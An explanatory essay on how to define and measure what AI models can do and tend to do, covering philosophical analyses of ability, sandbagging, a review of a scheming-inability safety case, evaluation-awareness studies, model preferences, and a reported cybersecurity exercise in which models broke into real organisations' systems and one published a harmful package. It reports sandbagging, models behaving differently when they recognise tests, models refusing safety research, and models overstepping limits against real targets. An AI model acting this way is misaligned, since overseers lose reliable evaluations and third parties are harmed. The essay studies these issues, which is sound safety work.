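Someone who knew only that the ticket program had got 10 tickets for 50 journeys couldn't tell whether it had attempted the other 40 purchases. The same problem arises with AI models. If someone asks a language model for working code and it doesn't produce any, it may be unable to, or it may have been doing something else, such as refusing. To say that the model can write the code is to make a conditional claim, that it would write the code if it tried.

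### "Could have" and "would have, if"

The philosopher G. E. Moore proposed a reading of this kind in 1912. He said he could have walked a mile in twenty minutes that morning, but couldn't have run two miles in five. He did neither, so the difference can't lie in what happened. Moore suggested that "I could have" often means "I would have, if I had chosen". A steamship makes no choices, but we can say it would have gone at 20 knots if its crew had chosen. The reading appealed to him because it means people could have acted otherwise even if everything has a cause, since a different choice would have led to a different act, whatever caused the actual choice.

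Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021) trace the idea to David Hume and report that many analytic philosophers accepted it until J. L. Austin and Keith Lehrer criticised it.

Austin (1961), in *Philosophical Papers*, describes missing a very short putt and kicking himself because he could have holed it. He means that he could have holed it in the conditions as they were, not that he would have holed it in better ones. He also can't mean that he would have holed it if he had tried, because he did try. Austin thought that human abilities sometimes just fail.

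Austin's missed putt is a good counterexample if "could have" refers to that one stroke. It doesn't refute the claim that a golfer would hole nearly all putts of that length if he tried, because one miss is compatible with "nearly all". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to John Langshaw Austin* points out that Austin himself distinguished general abilities from opportunities to use them and from particular uses.

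Lehrer's 1968 objection is harder to answer. A man has a pathological aversion to small red sweets because they remind him of drops of blood. If he chose to take one from the bowl in front of him, he would, since there is nothing wrong with his arm. But he can't bring himself to choose to. So it seems that he can't take one, even though it is true that he would if he chose to.

Some later philosophers treat an ability as a disposition to do something when one tries. Vetter and Jaster (2017) argue in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* that this view has some of the same problems as the old analysis.

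### A definition for AI models

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt the conditional analysis to machine learning. They call one instance of a task a query, such as a pair of numbers to add. The model is only the mathematical function that its trained parameters compute. The background conditions are whatever else affects the result, including the wording of the prompt, how words are picked from the model's output probabilities and any filter on what users see.

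Their definition, once we have settled what counts as success at a task X, is this:

A model is able to do X if and only if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds in doing X across queries where the aim of doing X best explains its output.

In this account, saying that a model M "tries" to do X is shorthand for saying that this aim best explains its output. The definition doesn't require the model to have a will, and the account doesn't depend on whether "trying" is the right word.

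The definition requires reliable success, not perfect success, so one wrong sum doesn't show that a model can't add, just as Austin's missed putt doesn't show that he couldn't have made it. Since the definition asks only for *some* set of conditions, a model that succeeds only with a well-written prompt still has the ability. Harding and Sharadin give the example of Kevin, an expert on Ming vases, who keeps his expertise in a badly lit room. Similarly, a perfect filter that blocked every harmful output would mask the model's ability to produce them without removing it, though the model and filter together would lack that ability.

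A model can give the right answers to a test of X while doing something else. This is a problem for the seemingly simpler definition that leaves out trying and says a model can do X if it reliably does X in some conditions. Kevin could score well because he has memorised which of the test vases are forgeries, or because he picks out the vases in the worst condition and those happen to be the forgeries. Harding and Sharadin cite real examples. The early language model BERT did well at judging whether a conclusion follows from some premises, largely by using three simple rules, such as answering yes if the conclusion shared enough words with the premises. Its performance dropped when researchers wrote examples on which the rules gave wrong answers. GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of questions about causes and effects.

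### Three ways to get 57

If someone asks a model for 23 + 34 and it answers 57, it has probably added the numbers. Now suppose they first tell the model to output 57 whatever the question is, or to output a random number between 50 and 60. The model may again answer 57, but this is no evidence that it can add.

Harding and Sharadin propose a test to tell these cases apart. The model counts as trying to do X if its output

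- changes when we change the input in a way that matters to X, and
- stays the same when we change the input in a way that doesn't matter to X.

For addition, replacing 23 with 24 matters and writing "plus" for "+" doesn't. We would expect these answers:

| Extra instruction | 24 + 34 | 23 plus 34 | Trying to add? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 57 | Yes |
| Always output 57 | 57 | 57 | No |
| Output a random number from 50 to 60 | Any of the 11 numbers | Any of the 11 numbers | No |

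A single rewording could fail to reveal that the model is answering at random, because a random answer has a one in eleven chance of matching the first. With three rewordings, the chance that all three answers match the first is about one in 1,300.

We can also test the rival explanation directly. If the model is repeating the number in the instruction, its answer should change when we change that number and stay the same when we replace "output" with "say". More generally, Harding and Sharadin advise finding inputs on which the two aims would lead to different outputs, as the researchers did with BERT.

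The test does not depend on whether 57 is the correct answer to 23 + 34. A model that answered 67 to 23 + 34, 68 to 24 + 34 and 67 to "23 plus 34" would count as trying to add and failing, because its answer rises by one when a number does and stays the same when the question is reworded. The test therefore meets the requirement that the antecedent, that the model tried, be identified independently of whether it succeeded.

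### Counting only the attempts

Harding and Sharadin build the test into a procedure for evaluating a model:

1. Decide what counts as doing X, and write many queries.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions.
3. Run every query through the model in each set.
4. Discard the outputs on which the model was not trying to do X, using a test chosen in advance.
5. If the model reliably succeeds on the remaining queries in at least one set of conditions, conclude that it can do X. Otherwise, conclude that it can't.

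In an invented example, we give a model 100 queries under one set of conditions. The test shows that it tries on 70 of them and refuses or does some other task on the other 30. It succeeds on 63 of the 70, so its success rate when it tries is 90%. Allowing for chance, the results fit a true rate between roughly 81% and 95%. Counting all 100 queries would instead give a success rate of 63%.

If we had instead counted the model as trying only when it succeeded, we would have kept 63 outputs, all successes, and reported a success rate of 100%. A model that tried on all 100 queries and got one right would also have scored 100%.

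The behavioural test can lead to a milder form of this mistake, because it can count careless attempts as non-attempts. Suppose a model tries to add on every query but slips at random, so that each answer has an 80% chance of being right and is otherwise equally likely to be any of ten wrong numbers. We reword each question once and keep the answer only if both versions agree. Both are right 64% of the time, and both give the same wrong number only 0.4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1). About 99% of the answers we keep are right, so a model that is right four times in five looks almost perfect.

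The definition doesn't require this result, because it asks which aim *best* explains the output. We could reword each question twenty times and check whether the most common answer goes up by one when we raise one of the numbers by one. If it does, addition explains the outputs better than random guessing, despite the mistakes. We would then keep all the answers to that question, including the wrong ones.

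### What the test leaves open

Testers can't use behaviour to distinguish two aims that would produce the same output for every input. Harding and Sharadin give the example of understanding a text and merely tracking which words tend to occur together, which no change to the input could tell apart if both produced the same outputs in all conditions. This matters little to someone who only wants to predict outputs. It is a bigger problem when two aims match on every input that testers have tried but might produce different outputs on others.

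We also need judgement to decide which changes are relevant. In translation, almost any change to the text alters the correct output, so irrelevant changes are hard to find. We can reword a question to check whether a model has memorised the answer, but it is unclear how much rewording would stop the model from drawing on the version in its training data. For these reasons, Harding and Sharadin don't think their test is the only way to identify trying. They suggest that researchers may also have to examine and intervene on a model's internal computations.

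A small number of attempts is weak evidence of what a model could do if it tried. If a model tries on only 5 of 100 queries and succeeds on all 5, its true success rate could be as low as 55%, because a model with that rate would get all five right about 5% of the time. Those five queries may also be unusually easy. If the model never tries, there are no attempts to count, and anyone who reads "if it tried, it would succeed" as a material conditional would have to say that it passes.

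Lehrer's objection also applies to AI models. Developers often train models on people's judgements of which outputs are better, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training usually affects how often a model tries to do harmful things, but not how well it does them when it tries. If the training worked perfectly, no prompt could ever get the model to try to produce hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most of us would say that the training had removed the ability, just as the man with the aversion can't take a sweet.

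They answer that they could add a requirement to the definition, so that a model can do X only if it has some action practically available and would typically do X if it tried that action. How available an action is to a language model depends on the probability of the outputs that would count as performing it. They also aren't sure that the conditional about the perfectly trained model is definitely true or false, because they use "trying" in such a thin sense.

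For practical decisions, reporting both how often a model tries to do something and how often it succeeds when it tries is more useful than reporting either rate alone. Suppose a model tries to help with one harmful request in a thousand and succeeds in 90% of those attempts. Over a million harmful requests, it would succeed about 900 times. Further training could make the model try more often without changing how often its attempts succeed.

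### Showing that a model could not do something

On this definition, showing that a model lacks an ability is much harder than showing that it has one. Testers can show that a model has an ability by finding one set of conditions in which it reliably succeeds when it tries. To show that it lacks the ability, they would have to rule out every set of conditions, but they can try only some of them, and a prompt they haven't tried might work.

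Low test scores have often understated what a model could do. Harding and Sharadin report that models do better on many tasks when they are given a few solved examples or prompted to write out their reasoning. They think the solved examples show the model which task to attempt, while writing out the reasoning makes an attempt more likely to succeed. Changing how the text is split into units before it reaches the model has also improved scores on a set of abstract puzzles. These examples date from 2023 or earlier, so we can't use them to estimate how much ability current testing methods still miss.

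Searching for better prompts can also lead testers to overestimate a model's ability. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering any question correctly, whatever the prompt. If testers try 50 prompts on 20 questions each, and the results are independent, there is about a 65% chance that at least one prompt will produce 15 or more correct answers. The testers should run the best prompt again on new questions before they conclude that it brings out a hidden ability.

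Another method is to train the model a little more on the task. Harding and Sharadin treat the result as a new model, because its parameters are different. But if it succeeds after very little training, they think this is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. They suggest measuring how hard the ability is to bring out by how much training is required.

It is hard to tell whether extra training revealed an ability or taught one, but a comparison can help. Suppose fifty examples raised one model from 10% to 90% on new problems, but left a similar model that we had good reason to think lacked the ability at 10%. Then the examples alone probably didn't teach the first model the skill. Without a comparison, a large improvement after a lot of training is weak evidence about what the original model could do. If training makes no difference, that is some evidence that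 the model lacks the ability, but a different training method might have worked.

A model might also deliberately do worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. The behavioural test doesn't rule this out. Suppose Kevin knows which vases are forgeries and deliberately gives the wrong answer every time. His answers change when the vase changes but not when only the lighting does, so he seems to be trying and failing. His score would show that he knows the answers, because someone guessing would be right about half the time, and getting all 100 vases wrong takes as much knowledge as getting them all right. An occasional deliberate mistake would be much harder to distinguish from an honest one.

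### The claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind made a claim of inability about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in a safety case published in 2025. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The argument went roughly as follows:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model (one pursuing aims that its developers didn't intend) would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation.
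2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. So it could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

The evidence for the second premise was that the model did poorly on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In April 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues published an outside assessment, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, with little contact with DeepMind.

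For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They judged that the results moderately support the claim that the model doesn't show such stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the stealth that would matter in actual use. They reached similar conclusions about situational awareness.

They gave no probabilities because those would be too subjective, but invented ones show why the same failures can support one claim well and the other badly. Suppose we initially think a model is equally likely to have or lack an ability, and that a model without it would fail the tests 95% of the time. If a model with the ability would fail only 5% of the time, a failure raises the probability that this model lacks it to 95%. If a model with the ability would fail half the time, because the tests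 are narrow or it might not try, the same failure raises that probability to only about 66%.

The reviewers had several reasons to think that a capable model might fail the awareness tests. Nine of the eleven tests required the model to notice that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file, so they largely repeated one test. The tests also mostly examined the model on its own. In use, it might have tools, a memory of earlier sessions and instructions that describe its surroundings, which could supply information it would otherwise have to work out. Finally, the tests recorded only what the model did, so they couldn't distinguish a model that didn't understand its situation from one that understood but didn't act.

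Barrett and colleagues complain that DeepMind offered no proof that the model wasn't sandbagging. Nobody could prove that, but they are right that the argument needs some evidence that the model was trying. They note that DeepMind didn't look inside the model or use methods designed to bring out hidden abilities. DeepMind had itself listed sandbagging and the model recognising the tests as possible weaknesses.

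Even if the evidence for the second premise were perfect, the first would still need defending. The reviewers cite two accidents that needed no stealth as counterexamples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. The reviewers define severe harm as starting at losses of $1 billion, so only the CrowdStrike update qualifies, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. It counts against DeepMind's headline claim, which covers any severe harm from a misaligned model, but much less against the narrower argument in the text, which covers harm through covert scheming.

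The reviewers also call the phrase "even if misaligned" untestable, which is too strong if they mean that no experiment could provide relevant evidence. In a simulated setting, testers could instruct a model to pursue a harmful aim in secret and see whether it succeeds. The model would then actually be pursuing such an aim. To apply the result to a model that had acquired the aim in training, the testers would need evidence that it would use its abilities in the same way and to the same extent.

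A more general objection is that tests of behaviour can't provide the confidence that such a claim needs. According to the reviewers, engineers of systems that could cause severe harm typically have to show that the probability of failure is around one in a billion. If a model fails at a harmful task in all of 100 independent attempts, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its success rate in those conditions is below about 3%. Lowering that bound to one in a billion would take about three billion attempts without a success.

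The reviewers judged the safety case by the standards for a decision to deploy a model, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to make such a decision or published it as research. As research, it deserves credit for setting out its argument clearly enough for outsiders to find the gaps, as the reviewers acknowledge. DeepMind could have made a more defensible claim by naming the tools and instructions the model had, the tasks it failed and the evidence that it was trying.

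## What an AI model prefers, and what it would do outside a test

Evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro was trying in DeepMind's tests would not show how it behaves in ordinary use. Developers who rely on tests also assume that a model would act the same way if it were not being tested. That assumption is mainly about propensity, or what a model tends to do when it has the choice.

Testers can't make the antecedent "if the model were not being tested" true, because any test makes it false. Logs of ordinary use contain cases where it is true, but most of them are routine, and developers want to know about situations that are rare or haven't come up yet. Testers can also disguise a test as ordinary use, but this can at most make a different antecedent true, that the model takes its situation for ordinary use. The result shows what would happen without the test only if the disguise works and testing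 affects the model's behaviour only when the model recognises the test.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether it states this or only represents it internally. As with "trying", we can use "recognise" and "believe" in a thin sense, to mean states that affect a model's output the way a belief would. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, the test works much like a fink.

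### The Evaluation Differential

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, propose measuring the effect on behaviour directly, without first settling what a model is aware of. They choose a type of behaviour, such as deceiving the user, and score it on the same tasks under two sets of conditions. Test-like conditions have the instructions, tools and formatting typical of a test, and the other conditions resemble deployment, meaning ordinary use. If P_T is the average score under test-like conditions and P_D the average under conditions resembling deployment, then

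Evaluation Differential = P_T − P_D.

The scoring rule has to be the same whether or not a transcript looks like a test. If a judge were stricter about deception in transcripts that look like tests, the scores would differ even if the model always behaved the same way.

Vishwarupe and colleagues use two imaginary models to show why an average score can't reveal the differential. Suppose half of the runs take place under each set of conditions:

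| | Test-like conditions | Conditions resembling deployment | Average score | Differential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching model | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Steady model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Someone who sees only the average can't tell these models apart, however many runs it covers. Reporting the two sets of conditions separately would reveal the difference, but an ordinary benchmark contains only test-like runs. The switching model and a model that would score 1 everywhere both score 1 on such a benchmark, just as the 300 purchases fitted both the simple rule and the day-train rule.

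In their worked example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and its developer claims that it schemes in at most 10% of cases in use. Suppose the differential is −20 percentage points, because the model schemes less when it is in a test. Then

P_D = 5% − (−20%) = 25%,

which is well above the limit, although the test result was below it. Any differential more negative than −5 points would make the developer's claim false.

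These figures are hypothetical, and the −20 would be hard to get in practice. If testers had measured scheming under conditions resembling deployment, they would have found the 25% directly, without subtracting. The subtraction is useful when the differential comes from somewhere else, such as similar tasks, but testers then need a reason to think it applies to the task being tested. Even a direct measurement comes from a test, because testers have to design the conditions that resemble deployment. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest asking people to guess which set of conditions each example came from, but warn that a model may notice features that people miss.

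Some claims about a model do not depend on whether it behaves differently outside tests. If a model solves a problem in a test, it can solve that problem under those conditions. A claim about how often it would solve such problems in use is weaker if we do not know how much its behavior differs between the two settings.

Some tasks exist only as tests. Typical examples, according to Vishwarupe and colleagues, are competitive benchmarks and scenarios that testers invent to provoke misconduct. Nobody can construct matching conditions of ordinary use for such a task, so the researchers classify the differential as undetermined and weaken any claim that depends on it. Until something like an invented scenario happens, people can only infer what the model would do from its behaviour in other situations.

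### What models state and what they represent

The easiest way to look for evaluation awareness is to read what a model writes. Testers usually have another language model search its answers, and any written reasoning they can see, for remarks that the situation may be a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used this method on six openly available models, each of which answered 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark three times. At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness.

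People can catch false alarms by checking the remarks that the searching model flags. But a low count of these remarks doesn't show that the models took the benchmark for ordinary use, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore treats stated awareness as a lower bound, and adds that companies often show outsiders only part of a model's reasoning.

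To measure how much a search misses, researchers need cases where they already know whether the model recognised the test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained for this purpose. Training suppresses any mention of awareness in the model's reasoning, but a separate marker labels each prompt. Researchers could use these labels to check other ways of detecting awareness. They would still need evidence that a method that works on this specially trained model also works on others.

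Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it recognises a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Anthropic did this with a natural language autoencoder, which describes a model's internal activity in words. Anthropic found such signs in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share.

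The low figure for real conversations suggests the method gives few false alarms there. But the programming problems also differ from those conversations in subject and format, so the method might be reacting to a style of problem. It would be fairer to compare the programming problems with programming requests from real users. Vishwarupe and colleagues also point out that the model's behaviour wasn't measured alongside its internal states, so these percentages don't show whether recognising a test changed what the model did.

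*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) shows how strongly format can affect probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to sort prompts into tests and ordinary use. Researchers usually train a probe on benchmark questions and real chat messages. Devbunova rewrote real chat messages as benchmark questions, for instance by adding four multiple-choice options, and a probe trained this way classified 94.5% of the rewritten messages as tests. Rewriting messages in a formal academic style had almost no effect, so the probe was reacting to the layout.

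She then trained a probe on examples in which layout and purpose varied independently, and its error rate on the rewritten messages fell to 7.2%. This probe also classified every informal test prompt correctly. But these prompts were opening lines from a single collection of test dialogues, and its training data included similar lines, so it may have learned to recognise the collection. Neither probe identified any of 920 prompts from safety benchmarks as tests. Devbunova studied only one fairly small model, and she doesn't claim that models lack evaluation awareness.

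Heidari and colleagues compared internal signs that a model recognises a test with stated ones. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to "a real user" or "an AI evaluator". In all six models, the probe distinguished benchmark prompts from real conversations better than chance, at least at the layer where it worked best. But its score hardly predicted which answers would mention a test, with correlations no larger than 0.19 in absolute value.

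That number slightly exaggerates the disagreement because mentions were so rare. If 5% of answers mention a test, the correlation can't exceed about 0.38, even if those answers have the most test-like probe scores. But in four of the six models, probes pointing in a random direction produced correlations at least as high as the real probe's. When Heidari and colleagues pushed a model's internal activity towards the test-like end of the probe, the model mentioned tests more often. So the probe picks out something that can affect what a model says about tests, but this doesn't show that it detects when a model recognises a test without intervention.

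### Changing what a model recognises

In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, took a more direct approach with OpenAI. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, models took more covert actions when the experimenters suppressed the models' reasoning about the situation, and fewer when the experimenters added reasoning that it was a test. Earlier in the same work, training against scheming had made covert actions less common but had also made the models more aware of their situation, so part of the apparent improvement may have come from models recognising the tests.

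An experiment of this kind is better evidence than a correlation that awareness affects behaviour. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) reports that models refuse more requests when they mention being tested, but a suspicious request could cause both the remark and the refusal. The paper also distinguishes remarks about capability tests from remarks about safety tests. The number of remarks about safety tests may not fall even if the total does.

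Other experiments have given mixed results. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* describes work in which Anthropic altered the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 so that it stated awareness of being tested less often. This sometimes made the model more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, in which adding or removing stated awareness had at most small effects on the answers of openly available reasoning models. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites another study, which compared how often 25 models complied with requests in the two kinds of setting and found a difference of more than 1% in only five of them. The effect of awareness therefore seems to depend on the model and the task.

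The intervention also needs checking. Deleting "this may be a test" from a model's reasoning leaves in place the prompt that led to the remark, so the model may still recognise the test. Adding "this is a test of my honesty" might improve behaviour just by mentioning honesty. The experimenters could check this by adding a sentence about honesty that doesn't mention a test. Even if an intervention removes only the model's awareness of being tested, Vishwarupe and colleagues note that a test that the model doesn't recognise still differs from ordinary use in many ways.

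### Comparing simulated work with real work

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, compares tests with real use. The researchers started with logs of the institute's own work with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, and had a language model summarise the task in each log. They then ran the same tasks in a simulated version of the assistant, in which another model played the user and made up the results of any commands.

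Models read pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and had to say which was more likely to come from a test. The best model, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. Most models scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Because the tasks were the same, any difference the models detected came from the simulated environment.

The disguise worked less well in the scenarios the researchers most wanted to study, where the model works as a research assistant at an AI company and has opportunities to sabotage safety research. Models could distinguish these scenarios from the real logs, often because the stakes seemed unusually high. Souly and colleagues think this may be unavoidable, since companies probably don't yet use models for such sensitive work. They add that models given the same tasks in real use would probably be just as suspicious, and the tests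 would still be a reasonable guide to their behaviour.

Across all the scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in an average of 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it. For the Opus 4.5 preview, the averages were 12.7% and 17.1%. These figures include passing mentions, and the models often went on to treat the situation as real. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning.

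There was no confirmed sabotage in the tests, but Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview often refused to help with safety research. Sonnet 4.5 also refused twice during the institute's real work, once when asked to help format descriptions of the scenarios for the report. Nobody was testing the model in those two cases, and it behaved as it had in the tests, though two cases are too few to establish a rate.

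Near-chance accuracy is good evidence that models can't easily tell simulated programming work from real work when asked. It is less direct evidence of what a model takes its situation to be while it is working, and a model could hide its ability by answering wrongly on purpose. Models' remarks about being tested are an imperfect check on this, because the model that plays the user can go back and try a different approach after the tested model mentions a test. The final version of a conversation may therefore show less awareness than there was.

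### What models say they prefer and what they choose

A model's behavior in ordinary use would be easier to predict if the model had stable preferences, because a preference found in one setting would be evidence about its choices in others. Researchers can ask a model what it prefers before offering it a choice, so they don't have to infer the preference from the choice.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), Zhou and Ackerman asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes in four areas, including animals and government policies. They used some of the choices to rank the outcomes for each model and area, then used the rankings to predict the other choices. The predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average and 88.9% in the worst case. This is strong evidence that the models' answers to such questions follow a stable ranking.

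The models' other behaviour matched the ranking less closely. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zhou and Ackerman also tried to use the preferences as incentives for better work and found no reliable effect. But in *Value Leakage* (2026), how long models persisted with a task that earned a donation depended on who would receive it. So a model's values may affect its effort in some tasks and not in others.

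Wang and colleagues make the broadest case for stable preferences. They tested 20 models from ten providers, and each model had to do the task it chose. In one experiment, they let models write whatever they liked, then used a language model to come up with questions that would produce similar writing. Given a choice, nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions to all nine categories of questions that people had posted on Quora.

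The models' free writing thus helped predict which questions they would later choose to answer. But the leisure questions were the only ones in this experiment that people hadn't written. The models generally preferred well-written questions, so they may have chosen the leisure questions partly for their style.

Another experiment let models choose between a short version of a task and one twice as long. Models were usually more likely to choose the short version when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. This was true even when the tasks needed the same amount of output, so the models weren't simply avoiding length.

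Some models strongly favoured an option because of its position on the page. Wang and colleagues corrected for position when they ranked the tasks, but not when they counted circular preferences. More capable models had fewer circular preferences among the questions (a correlation of −0.67). The trend was a little weaker without the six models that most favoured one position (−0.60). For a set of professional tasks, the correlation fell to −0.25 without such models, which could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues prefer to include every model, because circular choices are incoherent whatever causes them. Including every model is reasonable for measuring coherence, but it doesn't show whether a model prefers certain kinds of tasks.

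They argue that evaluation awareness threatens their results less than it threatens most others, because the choices have no obvious right answer and the models have to do the work they choose. The lack of an obvious right answer does help. But having to do the work gives a model a reason to choose carefully only if it already cares which work it does, and the experiments were meant to find out whether it cares.

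Other studies find that preferences change with how they are measured. In *Alignment Revisited* (2025), Gu, Wang and Han compared the principles that models stated when asked general questions with the decisions they made in detailed scenarios. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reports that the study found substantial differences. Wang and colleagues object that the decisions had no consequences. A model's decision to divert an imaginary trolley is still only a claim about what it would do.

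*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Wang et al., 2026) reports on models that had to choose actions with uncertain results. Preferences inferred from these choices described the models' later actions substantially better than stated preferences did. This is a reason to trust choices more than statements when predicting similar choices, but the study also found that the models were only moderately coherent.

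Even a model's choices may not carry over from one kind of task to another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated how much models cared about a partner's payoff and about the environment, separately for simple one-off decisions and for games in which the result also depended on the partner's moves. The models seemed to care more about both in the one-off decisions, but their preferences may have been the same in the games. A model might care about its partner's payoff but expect the partner to act selfishly. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need separate evidence of what the model expected.

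Changing the wording of a question can change its meaning. *Value Leakage* asked a model to rate an activity in four ways, including how much it would like the user to do the activity and how much it would personally enjoy it. A model could rate a dental check-up highly for the user and low for itself without contradicting itself. A better test of stability keeps the question the same and changes only details that shouldn't matter.

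In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025), researchers gave models everyday dilemmas twice, the second time naming the values that supported each action, and counted how often the decision stayed the same. Larger models were typically more consistent, and most models became more consistent after training on human values and instructions. This fits Wang and colleagues' evidence that preferences become more coherent as models become more capable.

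The evidence that a model has stable preferences is strongest when the new choices resemble the earlier ones. That might be enough for an economist who treats preferences as shorthand for choices of a particular sort. There is weaker evidence that one set of preferences guides a model's statements, its effort and its behaviour in games, so we can't yet use a ranking from one of these to predict the others with much confidence.

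### Measuring a propensity

Researchers usually measure a propensity by counting how often a model does something in a set of prompts, so the result depends on which prompts they choose. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that accounts for differences between prompts.

It builds on a standard model of ability. If a system has ability θ and a question has difficulty b, the probability of a right answer rises steadily with θ − b. More ability never hurts. But too much or too little of a propensity can both lead to mistakes, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give each question a lower limit l and an upper limit u. A system whose propensity θ is between these limits is likely to succeed. The probability of success is

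A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here a determines how sharply the probability falls outside the limits, and A makes the probability 1 halfway between them. With limits of −2 and 4 and the settings from one of their illustrations, a system at 1 always succeeds, one at −2 succeeds about 52% of the time, and one at −4 about 6%.

Suppose a system likes red things and has to choose the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. A language model estimates the limits for each question using a written guide. The researchers then find the value of θ that best fits the system's pattern of right and wrong answers.

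They tried this on twelve models and four propensities: liking red or blue, avoiding risk, introversion, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. They instructed each model to show a propensity at one of seven levels, from −3 to +3, and checked whether the estimate changed to match. For most models and propensities, the correlation between the instructed level and the estimate was at least 0.9. In a few cases it was much lower, such as 0.12 for introversion in the model Nemo.

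This is useful evidence that the measure works, because the researchers set the propensity rather than inferring it from the answers. But it only shows that the measure works when a model is instructed to seek risks. A model that seeks risks without being told to may do so in different situations, and the estimate of its propensity could be less reliable.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also tested whether propensities help predict success on other tasks. They trained a program to predict which questions a model would get right, first using descriptions of the abilities each question required, then adding descriptions of the propensities each question called for. When the program was tested on a benchmark it hadn't seen in training, the added descriptions raised its score by an average of 0.019 across six existing benchmarks. The score measures how well the program tells right answers from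 wrong ones, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. When the training data included questions from the same benchmarks, the score rose by only 0.0015, which could be chance.

The gain is small. It also doesn't show that a propensity measured on one task predicts behaviour on another, because the program received descriptions of the questions, not the model's estimated θ. A more direct test would measure risk aversion in multiple-choice questions and use the result to predict which models take risks in a long task.

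### When a simulated target was real

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had accidentally involved real targets. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a Claude model had to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the exercises. In six runs, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

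Their written reasoning shows that they drew different conclusions about their targets:

| Model | Runs | Conclusion about the target | What it did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Real, though in two runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise | Continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Simulated, after considering that it might be real | Continued |
| Internal research model | 1 | Simulated at first, and later real | Stopped |

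One claim we could test with these runs is "if the model had access to real systems during an exercise, it would leave them alone". In all six runs, the model had access to real systems and did not leave them alone. This includes the research model, which broke into a real system before it stopped.

A different claim is "if the model believed that its target was real, it would stop". Mythos 5's run doesn't test this, because the model didn't believe its target was real when it acted. Early on, it reasoned that publishing a harmful software package would be wrong if it were on the real internet. It was on the real internet, but it decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026. It then published the package, which ran on 15 real systems. Some of Milgram's participants made the opposite mistake and believed in harm that wasn't happening.

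The research model's run supports the claim about belief, and the Opus 4.7 runs count against it. Two of the Opus runs are ambiguous, because a model that thinks a real company has agreed to take part in an exercise believes that its target is real but doesn't believe that it is attacking an outsider. If we restricted the claim to cases where the model believes its target is real and outside the exercise, those two runs would no longer test it, but the other two might still refute it.

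These conclusions depend on the models' stated reasoning, which has the same weaknesses here as when testers use it to detect evaluation awareness. A tendency to finish the task could also have produced both the stated belief and the attack, because deciding that a target is simulated removes an objection to attacking it. Anthropic says the lengths Mythos 5 went to were less than ideal, even given what it believed.

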